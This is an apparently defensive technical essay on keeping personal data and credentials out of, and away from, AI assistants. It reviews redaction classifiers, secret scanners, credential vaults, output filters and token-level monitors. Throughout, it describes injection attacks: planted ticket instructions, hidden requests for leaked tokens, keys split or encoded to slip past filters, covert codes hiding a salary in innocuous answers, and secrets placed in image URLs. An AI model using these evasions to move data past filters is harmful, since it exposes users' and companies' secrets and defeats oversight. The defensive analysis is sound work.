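A redactor can be a classifier rather than a model that follows instructions. OpenAI's model card for Privacy Filter (2026) describes one small enough to run on a laptop. It scores each token against 33 labels. One label is for ordinary text, and the rest are divided equally among eight categories: people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers and credentials. The four labels in each category show whether a token begins, continues or ends a sensitive passage, or forms one by itself. A final step chooses a consistent sequence of labels, and the user can adjust it to remove more text or less.

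This design removes the usual route for an injection, because the classifier has no written policy for a document to override. But the classifier still uses the surrounding words to decide what is sensitive, so a hostile passage might change a label by, for example, making a real person look like a fictional character. Each of the classifier's eight layers attends to 128 tokens on either side, so words more than 8 × 128 = 1,024 tokens away can't change a token's scores.

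A company can't change the policy without training the classifier further. None of the eight categories covers salaries, so Privacy Filter might remove Anna's name and leave her pay beside her job title. OpenAI warns that the filter can miss uncommon names and perform worse on languages other than English. It recommends human review for sensitive uses and says the filter doesn't guarantee anonymity.

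Marking text doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. In *RedactionBench*, small language models trained for redaction did worse than even smaller models from the BERT and GLiNER families, which label passages in a text. This result is evidence about accuracy, not resistance to attack. A company could also run pattern rules, a classifier and an extractive language model separately and remove everything any of them marked. An attacker would then have to get a secret past all three, but the assistant would also lose more harmless text.

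### What redaction costs and what still leaks

Zhu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Entities are Created Equal*, tried to reduce the loss of useful information by hiding only some of the sensitive details. Their system, TRIP-RAG, works before indexing. It gives each name, age or other entity e a score:

Ψ(e) = S_priv(e) − 0.5 S_retr(e) − 0.4 S_knw(e)

S_priv estimates how much hiding the entity would reduce the privacy risk of the whole text. S_retr measures how closely the entity matches the document's topic, and S_knw measures how much hiding it would change the document's meaning. If the score is above a threshold, TRIP-RAG replaces the entity with a general phrase.

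In one example, a 32-year-old man asks a doctor whether any of three named medicines would help him and his wife conceive. TRIP-RAG hides his age and sex but keeps the names of the medicines. Full redaction replaces each name with "a medication", so nobody could tell which ones he meant. LPRAG, which replaces entities using random noise, turns two of the three names into "Wanting" and "Allegedly".

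Zhu and colleagues tested these methods on ChatDoctor, a collection of medical consultations, and EnronQA, a set of questions about workplace emails. They measured leakage with an attack designed to extract private details through the assistant's answers. Recall@5 compares the five documents found after anonymisation with the five found before it. ROUGE-L here compares the assistant's answer with the correct one. The utility figures below come from tests with the all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embedding model.

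| Method | ChatDoctor leakage | Recall@5 | ROUGE-L | EnronQA leakage | Recall@5 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.23 | 1.000 | 0.135 | 0.63 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| Full redaction | Not reported | 0.512 | 0.074 | Not reported | 0.447 | 0.249 |
| Paraphrase | 0.19 | 0.180 | 0.066 | 0.26 | 0.388 | 0.110 |
| LPRAG | 0.21 | 0.443 | 0.065 | 0.48 | 0.496 | 0.299 |
| TRIP-RAG | 0.17 | 0.683 | 0.095 | 0.33 | 0.702 | 0.444 |

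TRIP-RAG preserved much more usefulness than the alternatives, but the attack still had a leakage rate of 0.33 on EnronQA. The search also no longer returned about 30% of its original results on both collections. Paraphrasing leaked less on EnronQA, but it removed so much information that the answers had little in common with the correct ones.

The paper's abstract claims more than these results support. It describes TRIP-RAG's protection as comparable to full anonymisation, but the leakage results don't include full redaction. It also says that recall falls by less than 35%, but Recall@1 on ChatDoctor fell by 39% with this embedding model. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that their entity detector missed some details and that they evaluated only the ones it found. The true leakage could therefore be higher.

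Withholding passages can also hurt task performance. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment that dropped chunks according to how far their vectors were from the question's. This reduced copying from the source documents but lowered the ROUGE-L score on the task from 0.39 to 0.13.

### Working out what is missing

Text can still identify people after a detector has removed every name. *RAT-Bench* (2026) tests anonymised text by having a language model guess personal attributes from it. It distinguishes direct identifiers, such as names and phone numbers, from indirect ones, such as occupation, state of residence and date of birth. Indirect identifiers that are harmless separately can identify someone in combination. In a company of 400 people spread evenly across 20 job titles and five offices, a salary listed with a title and an office could belong to only four people. In a company with only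 one head of engineering, that title alone identifies the person.

SD-RAG treats its constraints as independent, so it may hide one fact but leave others that imply it. For example, if it removes Anna's salary but leaves a sentence saying that her bonus was 8,400, which was 10% of her salary, anyone can calculate that she earns 84,000.

Zhu and colleagues argue that an attacker has almost no chance of recovering an entity that TRIP-RAG has replaced with a general phrase such as "a person", because the phrase could stand for so many names. They compare versions of a text that differ only in the hidden entity, so replacing it with the same phrase makes them identical. But documents about two real people usually differ in many other ways, and any of those differences may help to identify them. In a salary file, where almost every row describes one person, withholding the whole file from anyone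 without permission is safer than trying to remove every clue.

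## Secret scanning and keeping credentials out of the model's context

No answer needs to contain a credential, so a company can remove passwords, keys and tokens from everything the model reads, provided it can find them. Developers first built secret scanners to check source code, but the same programs can check wiki pages, tickets and the output of an assistant's tools.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than in 2024. GitGuardian sells secret scanning, and the count depends on its own methods. Its new chart shows 21 million secrets for 2024, but an earlier edition gave 23.8 million, a figure cited in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026). Kenney and colleagues add that a detected string isn't necessarily a working credential.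 GitGuardian's figures here cover public code, whereas a company's assistant mostly reads internal documents. The Hacker News (2026), summarising GitGuardian's report, says internal systems are far more exposed than most organisations realise.

### How a scanner recognises a credential

Many services issue keys with a fixed prefix, which a scanner can find with a regular expression. Access keys for Amazon's cloud begin with AKIA, and some GitHub tokens begin with ghp_. The expression must also define where the key ends, and mistakes there are easy to overlook. Mishra (2026) tested for them in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* by generating credentials from scanners' own rules and placing them in 12 kinds of surrounding text. Mishra's own scanner applied the right rule at least 99.76% of the time in ten of them, but only 52% of the time when the credential ended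 in a hyphen. About one in 64 keys for the email service SendGrid ends that way, and the scanner missed all of those.

Gitleaks, a widely used open-source scanner, missed six of the nine credential types it could otherwise detect when a comma or closing bracket came straight after the credential. Developers may not notice this because they usually test scanners on keys in quotation marks, but a key on a wiki page could easily appear in brackets in the middle of a sentence.

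Some credentials have no recognisable prefix, so scanners also look for strings that seem random. The usual measure is Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the string taken up by its i-th distinct character. A single repeated character scores zero, and more varied strings score higher. *Rare Not Random*, a post by the developer of Gitleaks, gives the secret e2aa9ae57d893a1 as an example. Among its 15 characters, "a" appears four times, "e" and "9" appear twice each, and seven others appear once, so

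H = (4/15) log₂(15/4) + 2 × (2/15) log₂(15/2) + 7 × (1/15) log₂ 15 ≈ 3.11 bits

Gitleaks uses a cut-off of 3.5 bits for generic secrets, so this one scores too low. A harmless function name such as restart_billing_database_now scores 3.68, which is above the cut-off. The cut-off also excludes every string of 11 characters or fewer, however random, because a string of n characters can score at most log₂ n, and log₂ 11 is about 3.46.

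The same developer's newer scanner, Betterleaks, replaces entropy with a measure based on a tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens for a language model. Help Net Security's *Betterleaks* explains that ordinary language divides into long tokens and random strings into many short ones. Aikido, the security company that employs the developer, compared the two measures on CredData, a collection of labelled credentials from code. The tokenizer method had a recall of 98.6% and a precision of 57.3%, compared with 70.4% and 21.1% for entropy. Both methods sorted candidates that patterns had already selected, so these recall figures don't count secrets the patterns missed. A password made of ordinary words would also divide into long tokens, so the tokenizer method could mistake it for ordinary language.

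Nearby words can help a scanner recognize a credential. Twelve of the 43 rules in Mishra's scanner require a keyword such as "aws_secret" beside the string. TruffleHog, another common scanner, looks for credentials that belong together. In Mishra's tests, it reported none of the Amazon access keys that appeared alone, but all of them when the matching secret key was in the same file. Chunking can separate such a pair, so an application should scan each document before splitting it.

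A learned classifier can use more of the surrounding text. *IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that warns people before they post a credential in a software issue report. It selects candidates with 761 regular expressions. A small language model then uses a 200-character window of text to classify each candidate as a real secret or something harmless, such as a placeholder. But classifiers don't always learn something new. In *WildCode Revisited* (2025), the most useful features for a simpler classifier were the proportion of digits and the entropy, which older scanners could already measure.

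A scanner can test whether a credential works by sending it to the service that issued it. If the service accepts it, the company knows the alert is real and urgent. A failed test is weaker evidence, because the scanner may have tried the wrong account or been unable to reach the right system. For example, an outside scanning service couldn't log in to a billing database on a private network. In Betterleaks, each detection rule can define its own validity check, according to Aikido.

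### Precision and recall in recent tests

Rahman et al. and Mishra each compared a tool of their own with Gitleaks and TruffleHog, two scanners that neither team developed.

| Test | Scanner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue reports, Rahman and colleagues | Gitleaks | 49.1% | 90.2% |
| Issue reports, Rahman and colleagues | TruffleHog | 55.4% | 93.9% |
| Issue reports, Rahman and colleagues | IssueGuard | 92.5% | 92.9% |
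| Generated credentials, Mishra | Gitleaks | 100% | 80–90% |
| Generated credentials, Mishra | TruffleHog | 100% | 60% |

The issue reports are closer to the wiki pages and tickets that an assistant reads. But Rahman and colleagues built their test set from strings that their regular expressions had found. The set therefore excludes passwords with no recognisable pattern, so recall on ordinary company documents is probably lower.

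Mishra's test was unusually hard for TruffleHog because each credential was alone in its file. In a more realistic settings file, TruffleHog detected about 83% of the credentials. Mishra also ran TruffleHog without live checks because the test machine couldn't contact the issuing services. The test contained 400 credentials of only ten types, and each scanner detected either every credential of a given type or none. Mishra therefore treats the results as ten observations and finds no statistically significant difference between the tools.

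When Rahman and colleagues tested IssueGuard on 178 real repositories, its precision fell to 51%, with recall at 87%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 64.2% for secrets. They also report an average F1 score of 81.6%, but that average includes recognising harmless strings, which is much easier.

The number of false alarms also depends on the text being scanned. In three open-source projects, Gitleaks flagged 12 strings and TruffleHog flagged 27, and Mishra treated all of them as false alarms. *Argus* (2025) found the opposite ranking across ten popular repositories, with 635 false alarms from Gitleaks and 370 from TruffleHog. A company choosing a scanner would learn more from testing it on a sample of its own documents than from these published counts.

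Recall can be far lower on unfamiliar kinds of text. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested nine scanners on 194 credentials exposed by live web applications. The best, SecretSifter, had a recall of 77.8% and a precision of 86.3%. Another, Titus, had a precision of 78.4% but a recall of only 20.6%.

### Why most alerts can be false

A scanner with a low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because few chunks contain a credential. Suppose a company's index has 1,000,000 chunks, 500 of which contain a credential, and the scanner catches 80% of those but also flags 0.5% of the clean chunks. It will flag 400 chunks that contain a credential and about 5,000 that don't, so about 93% of the flagged chunks will be false alarms.

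| | Contains a credential | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | About 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 100 | About 994,500 |

Only 400 of about 5,400 alerts are real, which is a precision of about 7%. In general,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of chunks that contain a credential, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. To reach a precision of even 50%, this scanner would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.04% of clean chunks.

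Whether 5,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what the company does with them. If a person spent one minute on each alert, the full list would take 90 hours. If the application automatically masked each flagged string, about 0.5% of the clean chunks would lose a string, and many of those would still be useful. The company can therefore use a more sensitive scanner for automatic masking than for human review. Reviewers could concentrate on alerts that a live check has confirmed, but they would also need to sample the rest, because not every credential can be checked that way.

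A second-stage classifier would shorten the list. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.985 for a language model that classified 1,500 secrets and 1,500 harmless strings. If its errors were evenly divided between the two groups, it misclassified about 1.5% of each. At the same rates, it would reduce the 5,400 alerts to 394 real ones and 75 false ones. Precision would rise to 84%, still well below the 98.5% implied by the test, where half the strings were secrets. The classifier also couldn't recover the 100 credentials that the first scanner had missed.

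### Where to scan

Ingestion is the easiest place to scan thoroughly. The scanner can read each whole document, and the company has time for live checks and human review because nobody is waiting for an answer. But as with any redaction before indexing, the company must reprocess old documents when its rules change.

A scan just before the application builds the context can check text that never went through ingestion, such as a key a user pasted into the chat. Kenney and colleagues recommend blocking pasted keys and offering the user a safer way to connect the service, because one key can end up in the conversation history, logs, the assistant's memory and generated code.

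This scan has to be quick, and the application has to act on the result without waiting for a person. IssueGuard took an average of 198 milliseconds from the end of typing to the warning, and the classifier accounted for about ten of those. Users would hardly notice a similar delay in an assistant that takes several seconds to answer.

Scans of documents and questions don't cover what tools return while the assistant is working, so the application should also scan each tool result before adding it to the context. It can scan the model's answer too, as *PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) does while the model is still writing, but by then any credential in the context has already reached the model.

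Logs should also be scanned before they are stored. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source program of the same name that records what AI agents do. The program scans and redacts its files before it completes a record, then scans the redacted files again and saves the result. The second scan can catch a failed redaction, but it can't find a type of credential that the scanner has no rule for.

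### Credentials in program output

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that program output is a common source of exposed credentials. A skill is a package that adds an ability to an AI agent, such as reading a calendar. It usually combines written instructions for the model with scripts the agent can run. Many skills need a credential to use an outside service.

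The researchers randomly sampled 10% of the skills on SkillsMP, an online marketplace, for a total of 17,022. They searched the instructions and code for signs of unsafe credential handling and kept the 3,156 skills that showed them. They then ran each of these in an isolated environment with fake credentials, three times under normal conditions and three times with an injected instruction in the content the skill read. Three reviewers examined the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously and confirmed problems in 520, or 3.1% of the full sample. They judged 83 of these malicious and attributed the other 437 to developers' mistakes.

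Debug logging accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues caused by mistakes (73.5%). Developers often print a variable to check that a program works, and may print an access token along with it. Only the developer sees this output when the program runs on their own computer, but an agent framework captures it and adds it to the model's context. A user can then ask the model for the token, or an attacker can hide a request for it in a web page that the model reads.

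The 73.5% figure excludes the 337 issues in malicious skills. With those included, debug logging accounts for 59% of the total. A token in the context hasn't necessarily reached an attacker, but the injection tests suggest that an attacker could often obtain it, since 237 of the skills leaked credentials mainly or only when the researchers included a hidden instruction.

Chen and colleagues also found signs of AI-assisted programming in 72% of the cases where developers had written a credential directly into a skill. They suggest that coding assistants spread this habit. They don't report the share of all skills built with such help, so the 72% could reflect how common AI-assisted programming is.

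The 3.1% could be too low for this marketplace because the researchers ran only skills that their initial search had selected. Their code analysis covered Python and JavaScript, and didn't follow a credential from one variable to another. Other marketplaces may have different rates, but the exposure of credentials through program output is likely to matter there too, because it results from how agent frameworks handle that output. Chen and colleagues recommend that frameworks remove recognisable credentials from program output before the model reads it, and that developers scan skills before publishing them.

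### What scanners miss

NovaFabric's documentation lists several types of secret that its scanner misses, including private keys in the common PEM format, two kinds of access token, ordinary passwords, connection strings and several cloud providers' keys. NovaFabric stores the text of model calls at every recording level, so any of these secrets could remain in its records unless the operator adds a separate masking step. Other scanners detect some of these types but have gaps of their own.

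Ordinary passwords are especially hard for scanners to detect. The billing database password might be the name of the company's first office followed by a year. A scanner may catch it after the word "password", but not in a sentence such as "log in with the usual one, Harbour2009". The company could search its documents for the exact passwords it knows, without needing a pattern, but it would then have to protect the list that the search program uses.

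A connection string combines a database's address, username and password in one line. Its structure is easy to recognise, but manuals often contain the same structure with placeholders instead of real values. Six of the ten false alarms that Mishra's scanner produced on real code came from one such template.

Chunking can also split a credential in two. If an application cuts a document every 2,000 characters without overlap, a 40-character key at a random position has about a 2% chance of crossing a cut (39/2,000 ≈ 0.02). The scanner's pattern may then match neither half, but a model that receives both chunks could reassemble the key. Scanning the document before splitting it avoids this.

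Encoding hides a key from a simple pattern match. One developer in the skills study had stored a secret in Base64, an easily reversed encoding that uses letters, digits and a few symbols. Mishra didn't test encoded credentials but thinks they are the most likely source of another class of errors. Open Source For You's *Open Source Successor To Gitleaks Arrives With Launch Of Betterleaks* reports that Betterleaks can detect secrets encoded two or three times.

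Encryption can hide a credential in the same way, even if the program carries the means to decrypt it. In *SecretSifter* (2026), 37 of 198 values from web applications were in encrypted configuration data, and SecretSifter was the only scanner to recover them with default settings. That result comes from the paper's test of its own tool. All the values came from a single security assessment, so encrypted values may be less common elsewhere.

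A text scanner also can't read a screenshot of a settings page. If the answering model accepts images, it may read a password the scanner never checked. The application can first convert images to text and scan the result, though a misread character could prevent a match.

### After the scanner finds a credential

If the scanner finds the database password on the wiki page, the application should quarantine the affected chunk, excluding it from search until someone has dealt with it. Otherwise, the assistant could quote the password while the alert is waiting for review.

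The company has to revoke the password as well as delete it from the page, because copies may remain in the page's history, old conversations and backups. Chen and colleagues found that credentials developers had removed from public repositories were still in more than 50 independent copies of those repositories.

Revoking a credential stops it from working, while rotating it means replacing it with a new one and updating every program that used it. If the database logs contain an unexplained login, the company should revoke the password immediately, even if this interrupts billing. If there is no sign of misuse, the administrator can create a new account, move the billing software to it and then close the old one. This avoids interrupting billing but leaves the exposed password working for longer.

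Rotation is slow when nobody knows which programs use a password. Kenney and colleagues recommend recording each credential's owner, permissions, expiry date and rotation procedure, and practising the procedure before an emergency. Automatically expiring credentials limit the damage when rotation is late. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists short-lived tokens among the available methods, but finds that agent systems still lack standard practices for handling secrets.

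The wiki page still has to explain how to restart the database, but the company can replace the password with a reference, such as the name "billing-db". The name gives a reader no access by itself. A trusted program outside the model checks that the engineer may restart the database, and only then uses the name to find the real credential.

### How a credential vault works

A credential vault stores secrets separately from the agent, and a program called a broker uses them on the agent's behalf. For example, when an engineer asks the agent to restart a database, the model requests the restart using the name "billing-db". The broker checks the request, retrieves the credential and sends it only to the address the company has configured. The model receives only the result.

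Many agents receive the credential in a file or an environment variable, a setting that programs on the same machine can read. Jin, Guo and Cheung (*CapSeal*, 2026) point out that such an agent can both use the secret and reveal it. Their design instead gives the agent permission for specified web requests and remote commands, which a local broker carries out. They have built a prototype and plan to test it against prompt injection and tool misuse.

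*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare system that runs a small proxy beside each agent. The agent sends requests to the proxy without a key, and the proxy adds the key before forwarding them. It also limits how often the agent can make requests, which services it can contact and how much data it can send. An earlier audit of that system found credentials in start-up and configuration files that every program on the machine could read. With the proxy, the agent has no credentials to leave in such files.

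Kenney and colleagues tested a commercial vault made by their employer, Corvic AI. They ran code in the isolated environment that Corvic's agents use and connected it to one service at a time, first the FRED economic data service and then GitHub. They used 16 probes and specified the expected result of each in advance.

The code made an authenticated request to GitHub without having a GitHub credential. The researchers found no credential in the environment variables, in 12 common file locations or in the request that the code prepared. They also sent requests to three websites that return whatever they receive, and none returned a credential. OpenAI's service rejected requests as unauthenticated, so the vault hadn't sent it the GitHub key. All 16 security probes passed.

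FRED rejected the request because of a configuration error. The vault had stored the service's key as a request header, but FRED requires it in the web address. The key didn't leak, and Kenney and colleagues count this as a functional failure, not a security failure. As a result, only the GitHub connection showed that the vault could authenticate a request.

These results are a useful check of the basic design, but the test was small and the vendor chose the probes. Kenney and colleagues didn't test redirects to another website, the renewal of access tokens or an attack on the approved service. Such an attack matters because the vault sends the service a real credential. If the service repeated that credential in an error message, the model could receive it, so the broker should scan responses too.

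A vault also puts many credentials in one place. In June 2024, the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored for their hosted applications, and advised affected users to rotate them. The disclosure didn't establish that an attacker had taken or used every secret, but it shows why a company must be able to replace all the credentials in a vault quickly.

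### When a hijacked agent uses a hidden credential

An attacker can sometimes exploit a credential without seeing it. Suppose the support assistant can use "billing-db" to look up invoices, and a customer's ticket contains an instruction to retrieve every other customer's invoices. If the model complies, the broker recognises the assistant, adds the correct password and sends the request. The database returns the invoices to the assistant, and the attacker may then be able to make the assistant send them out.

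*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a service which accepts a fixed key can't distinguish the intended agent from an injected call from the key alone. OAuth tokens, which let an application act for a user with specified permissions, are more precise but have a similar weakness. A permission such as email.send allows the agent to send email but doesn't specify the recipient or content.

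Kenney and colleagues rated several threats before and after adding a vault, multiplying scores of one to five for likelihood and impact. The rating fell from 25 to 4 for secrets pasted into prompts, but only from 25 to 12 for indirect prompt injection and from 20 to 15 for connections with too many permissions. These ratings are the vendor's judgements, not measured risks, but the reasoning is sound. A vault prevents an attacker from copying the key and using it elsewhere, but doesn't reduce what the key allows.

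The company therefore has to limit the operations as well as hide the credential. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate credentials for reading and writing, and a fixed policy outside the model that checks each request's destination, action and amount of data. They also recommend requiring a person's approval for actions such as deletion, money transfers and bulk exports. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping an agent's keys in secure hardware and requiring a person to sign a statement of what the agent may do with them, with further approval for individual actions.

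For the support assistant, the broker could allow only invoice lookups for the customer whose ticket is open. As with tenant identifiers, the customer's identity should come from the ticket system, not the model. A planted instruction could then make the assistant retrieve that customer's invoices, but not anyone else's. If the assistant were instead allowed to run any database query, hiding the password from the model would do little to protect other customers' invoices.

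## Checking the answer and closing the ways out

A vault can keep credentials away from the model, but an assistant has to read an invoice or a salary to explain it. Once that information is in the context, the application can still check the model's output and limit where it can be sent.

### Filters that compare wording

The simplest output filter compares the answer with a list of protected strings, such as known passwords, and removes any match. For longer passages, a filter can compare n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. It divides the protected text and the answer into overlapping runs of, say, eight words, then removes the parts of the answer that match. Most such filters first normalise both texts, for example by ignoring capitals and punctuation.

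Liu and colleagues found that when an attacker had models break up copied text with separators, a filter that compared the literal text missed 95.7% of the copying by Qwen3-8B and all of the copying by Phi-4-14B. A filter that normalised the text first missed none. An attacker who requested a passage in pieces over four turns got past the normalising filter in one of 39 cases with Qwen3-8B and four of 52 with Phi-4-14B. Checking all the answers in a session together stopped these attempts too.

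In these tests, the filter changed between 7% and 17% of answers to ordinary questions, depending on the model, but average accuracy fell by at most 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Many companies already use data-loss prevention (DLP) software to check outgoing email and uploads. A DLP rule combines a detector with a condition and an action. For example, it might block any message that contains a card number and is addressed to someone outside the company. The same rules can check an assistant's answers, but pattern-based detectors miss a salary mentioned in ordinary prose, as they do in redaction.

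### Blocking copied text while facts get through

Liu and colleagues also tested whether preventing a model from copying a document prevents it from revealing the document's facts. They used 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers, the same set as in their test of missing permission labels. People wrote three questions about the facts in each document, and the attacker never saw the questions. An access policy determined which documents the model could use and which of those it could quote.

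Liu and colleagues tested four controls. A permission filter removed documents the user could not access, and a similarity threshold removed documents that were not close enough to the question. A prompt told the model to summarise in its own words, and a normalised 8-gram guard checked the answer. The researchers used Qwen3-8B as the main model, Phi-4-14B to replicate the results, and Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B for further exploration.

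The attacker was a program that could ask three questions about each document. It saw the released text, refusals and redactions, and used them to choose its next question. The table shows the results for the two models tested, with 40 documents for each combination of controls. Copying means reproducing at least 20 consecutive tokens, including in an encoding the attacker could reverse.

| Controls | Copying, Qwen3-8B | Facts recovered, Qwen3-8B | Copying, Qwen2.5-3B | Facts recovered, Qwen2.5-3B |
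|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 60.0% | 67.5% | 40.8% |
| 8-gram guard | 0.0% | 48.3% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Summary prompt and guard | 0.0% | 39.2% | 0.0% | 14.2% |
| Permission filter and guard | 0.0% | 22.5% | 0.0% | 18.3% |
| All three | 0.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% | 17.5% |

The zeros for copying follow from the guard's design. A copied run of 20 tokens contains 20 − 8 + 1 = 13 overlapping 8-grams, and the guard removes all of them. The guard's effect on fact recovery is much less certain. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 60.0% to 48.3%, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (46–73% without the guard and 37–61% with it).

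With the guard on, the attacker had recovered 3.3% of the facts from Qwen3-8B after one question, 5.0% after two and 48.3% after three. A company that tested the guard with only one question per document would have concluded that it worked almost perfectly.

The 48.3% includes more than leaked secrets. The policy allowed the model to use some documents without quoting them, which probably explains part of the 22.5% that remained recoverable with the permission filter on. The models may also have learned some facts in training, since the attacker recovered 62.7% of facts about guarded Wikipedia articles but only 24.4% of those about scientific papers. But training doesn't explain most of the recovery. In a separate test with seven questions and no controls, putting the document in the context raised recovery from Qwen3-8B by 43.3 percentage points.

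The automatic scoring may also have missed leaks, because it looked for exact answers. In a sample rated by people, it detected only about half of the answers in which the raters saw some recovery.

The two remaining controls had small benefits relative to their drawbacks. In the study's main planned comparison, the summary prompt changed fact recovery from Qwen3-8B by −0.4 percentage points (95% interval −8.3 to 7.5). The similarity threshold reduced recovery by 10 points in the seven-question test, but it also excluded useful documents, and the model's score for finding the right answer to ordinary questions fell by 11.5 points.

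### Paraphrases, codes and credentials

A filter that matches wording can't stop a paraphrase. Suppose the salary file contains "the head of engineering earns 142,000 a year". An assistant that answers "she makes just over 140k" has revealed the salary without repeating any run of eight words. A filter that matched runs of two or three words would catch more leaks, but it would also remove common phrases such as "head of engineering". A second model that judged the meaning of the answer could catch this paraphrase, but it would probably miss a salary written in code.

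A planted instruction can define a code in which, for example, a meeting date stands for a revenue figure. If a filter would accept any of M different answers, the model's choice among them can convey up to log₂ M bits. For example, if a customer repeatedly asks the assistant to recommend one of 16 products, each reply can convey four bits. Five replies could convey the 17 bits needed for a salary, and every reply would look normal.

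Exact matching works better for credentials, because a key with one wrong character is useless. PRISM, the monitoring system built by Tapwal and colleagues, checks for exact matches. It stores a hash (a scrambled fingerprint) of every run of eight characters in each registered secret and compares these hashes with hashes of the answer, so the application doesn't have to store the secrets in readable form.

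The hashes still need protection. There are about 2.2 × 10¹⁴ possible runs of eight letters and digits, and a computer that made ten billion guesses a second could try them all in about six hours. Each run shares seven characters with the next, so recovering one run would make the rest of the key easy to guess. A keyed hash prevents this if the company stores the hashing key separately from the hashes.

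Encoding a key or splitting it up can defeat simple matching. Tapwal and colleagues reformatted leaked credentials in eight ways and tested several scanners on them. The scanner detect-secrets found 98.6% of the original credentials but only 4.1% after the researchers put a space after every four characters. TruffleHog's detection rate fell from 67.6% to 4.1% when they converted the credentials to hexadecimal. An exact-match filter can ignore spaces and decode common formats before it compares, but it can't decode every possible encoding. It also has to check the whole conversation, because the model could split a key across two answers.

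### Detecting a credential as the model writes it

PRISM's main defence monitors the model's output one token at a time. It relies partly on entropy, which here measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. When a model copies a key, it is almost certain of each token. If it gives the correct token a probability of at least q, and its vocabulary contains V tokens, the entropy can be no higher than

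h(q) + (1 − q) log₂(V − 1)

where h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q), for any q above 1/V. With 32,000 tokens and q = 0.99, the limit is about 0.23 bits, compared with a maximum of about 15 bits when every token is equally likely.

A model must be nearly certain of its output, and so have low entropy, to copy a secret reliably. But its entropy is also low when it quotes a public address or completes a common phrase, so low entropy doesn't prove that it is copying a secret. Tapwal and colleagues found that entropy averaged 0.094 of its maximum in leaking outputs and 0.183 in clean ones. The standard deviation was 0.14 in both groups, so they overlapped heavily.

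For this reason, PRISM combines 16 signals. They include entropy, the concentration of probability on a few tokens, text that resembles an identifier, words related to credentials, and recent tool use. A logistic regression turns the signals into a risk score,

r = σ(w · f + b)

where f contains the signals, w their learned weights and b a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.30, PRISM lets the token through. Between 0.30 and 0.60 it replaces the token with a mask, and from 0.60 upwards it stops generation. Text resembling an identifier received the largest weight, followed by concentration and low entropy. Seven of the signals received no weight at all.

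The researchers trained the classifier on runs of 195 tasks in a simulated healthcare repository, then tested it on 2,000 tasks in a simulated payments repository with 40 secrets. Four agents worked on each task in turn: a planner, a researcher, a coder and an executor. They used different models, each with seven to nine billion parameters. The tasks covered 13 types of attack and ranged from ordinary requests to explicit demands for credentials.

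| Defence | How it works | Tasks that leaked a secret | Filtering time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 71.2% | |
| Presidio | Detects personal data, much like a DLP rule | 65.8% | 13.7 ms |
| TruffleHog | Scans for patterns and randomness | 64.2% | 4.0 ms |
| detect-secrets | Scans mainly for randomness | 43.3% | 3.3 ms |
| Gradient-boosted classifier | Classifies finished text | 19.2% | 7.2 ms |
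| Span tagger | Labels credentials in finished text | 15.0% | 19.9 ms |
| PRISM | Monitors text during generation | 0.0% | 5.5 ms |

The comparison favours PRISM somewhat, because the other tools ran with their default settings and Presidio's main purpose is to find personal data. A company would normally add its own rules for the credentials it uses.

Tapwal and colleagues report a recall of only 0.712 for PRISM, which seems inconsistent with zero leaks. They explain that PRISM can miss a suspicious passage and still prevent a complete leak. A simpler explanation is that they may have divided the prevented leaks by all 2,000 tasks, when only 1,424 leaked without a defence. That would make 0.712 the highest possible score. For eight of the nine defences, the reported recall equals the fall in the leak rate. The span tagger, for example, cut the leak rate from 71.2% to 15.0%, a fall of 56.2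 percentage points, and its reported recall is 0.562.

PRISM's effect on legitimate work is less clear. The paper reports that PRISM changed only 10.7% of tasks, none of them clean. But that is 214 tasks, and PRISM would have had to change far more to stop 1,424 leaks. The paper also reports that 67.9% of all tasks, including about 31% of the clean ones, scored high enough for PRISM to stop generation. PRISM may therefore interrupt many more legitimate answers than the 10.7% suggests.

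PRISM also may not work quite as the entropy argument implies. In 18 of the 25 interventions analyzed, PRISM first acted at the planner, before any agent had retrieved a secret. Tapwal and colleagues consider this a useful early warning. The planner had no credential to copy, though, so PRISM was often reacting to something about the task.

PRISM detected at least 95.9% of the reformatted credentials described above, but that result may not hold when a model encodes a key itself. Its average risk score stayed at about 0.75 for every format, possibly because the researchers changed the text after generation and kept the original signals. They acknowledge that they didn't test attackers who deliberately manipulate those signals. PRISM also needs the model's token probabilities, which a commercial provider may not supply. In a separate test of 200 tasks, a text-only version leaked secrets in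 1.4% of them.

In one of the study's analyses, 34 of 78 messages between agents contained at least one secret, which is a good reason to check these messages as well as the final answer.

### Images, link previews and web requests

An application needs egress control for every channel through which data can leave, including some that need no action from the user.

Many chat windows automatically load images from any web address in the model's answer. A planted instruction can make the model put a secret in such an address, and the user's browser then sends the secret to the attacker's server. *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* (Willison, 2023) describes OpenAI's first remedy, a check on whether each image was safe before ChatGPT displayed it. Blocking all outside images is simpler and more reliable, but users then lose legitimate charts and photographs.

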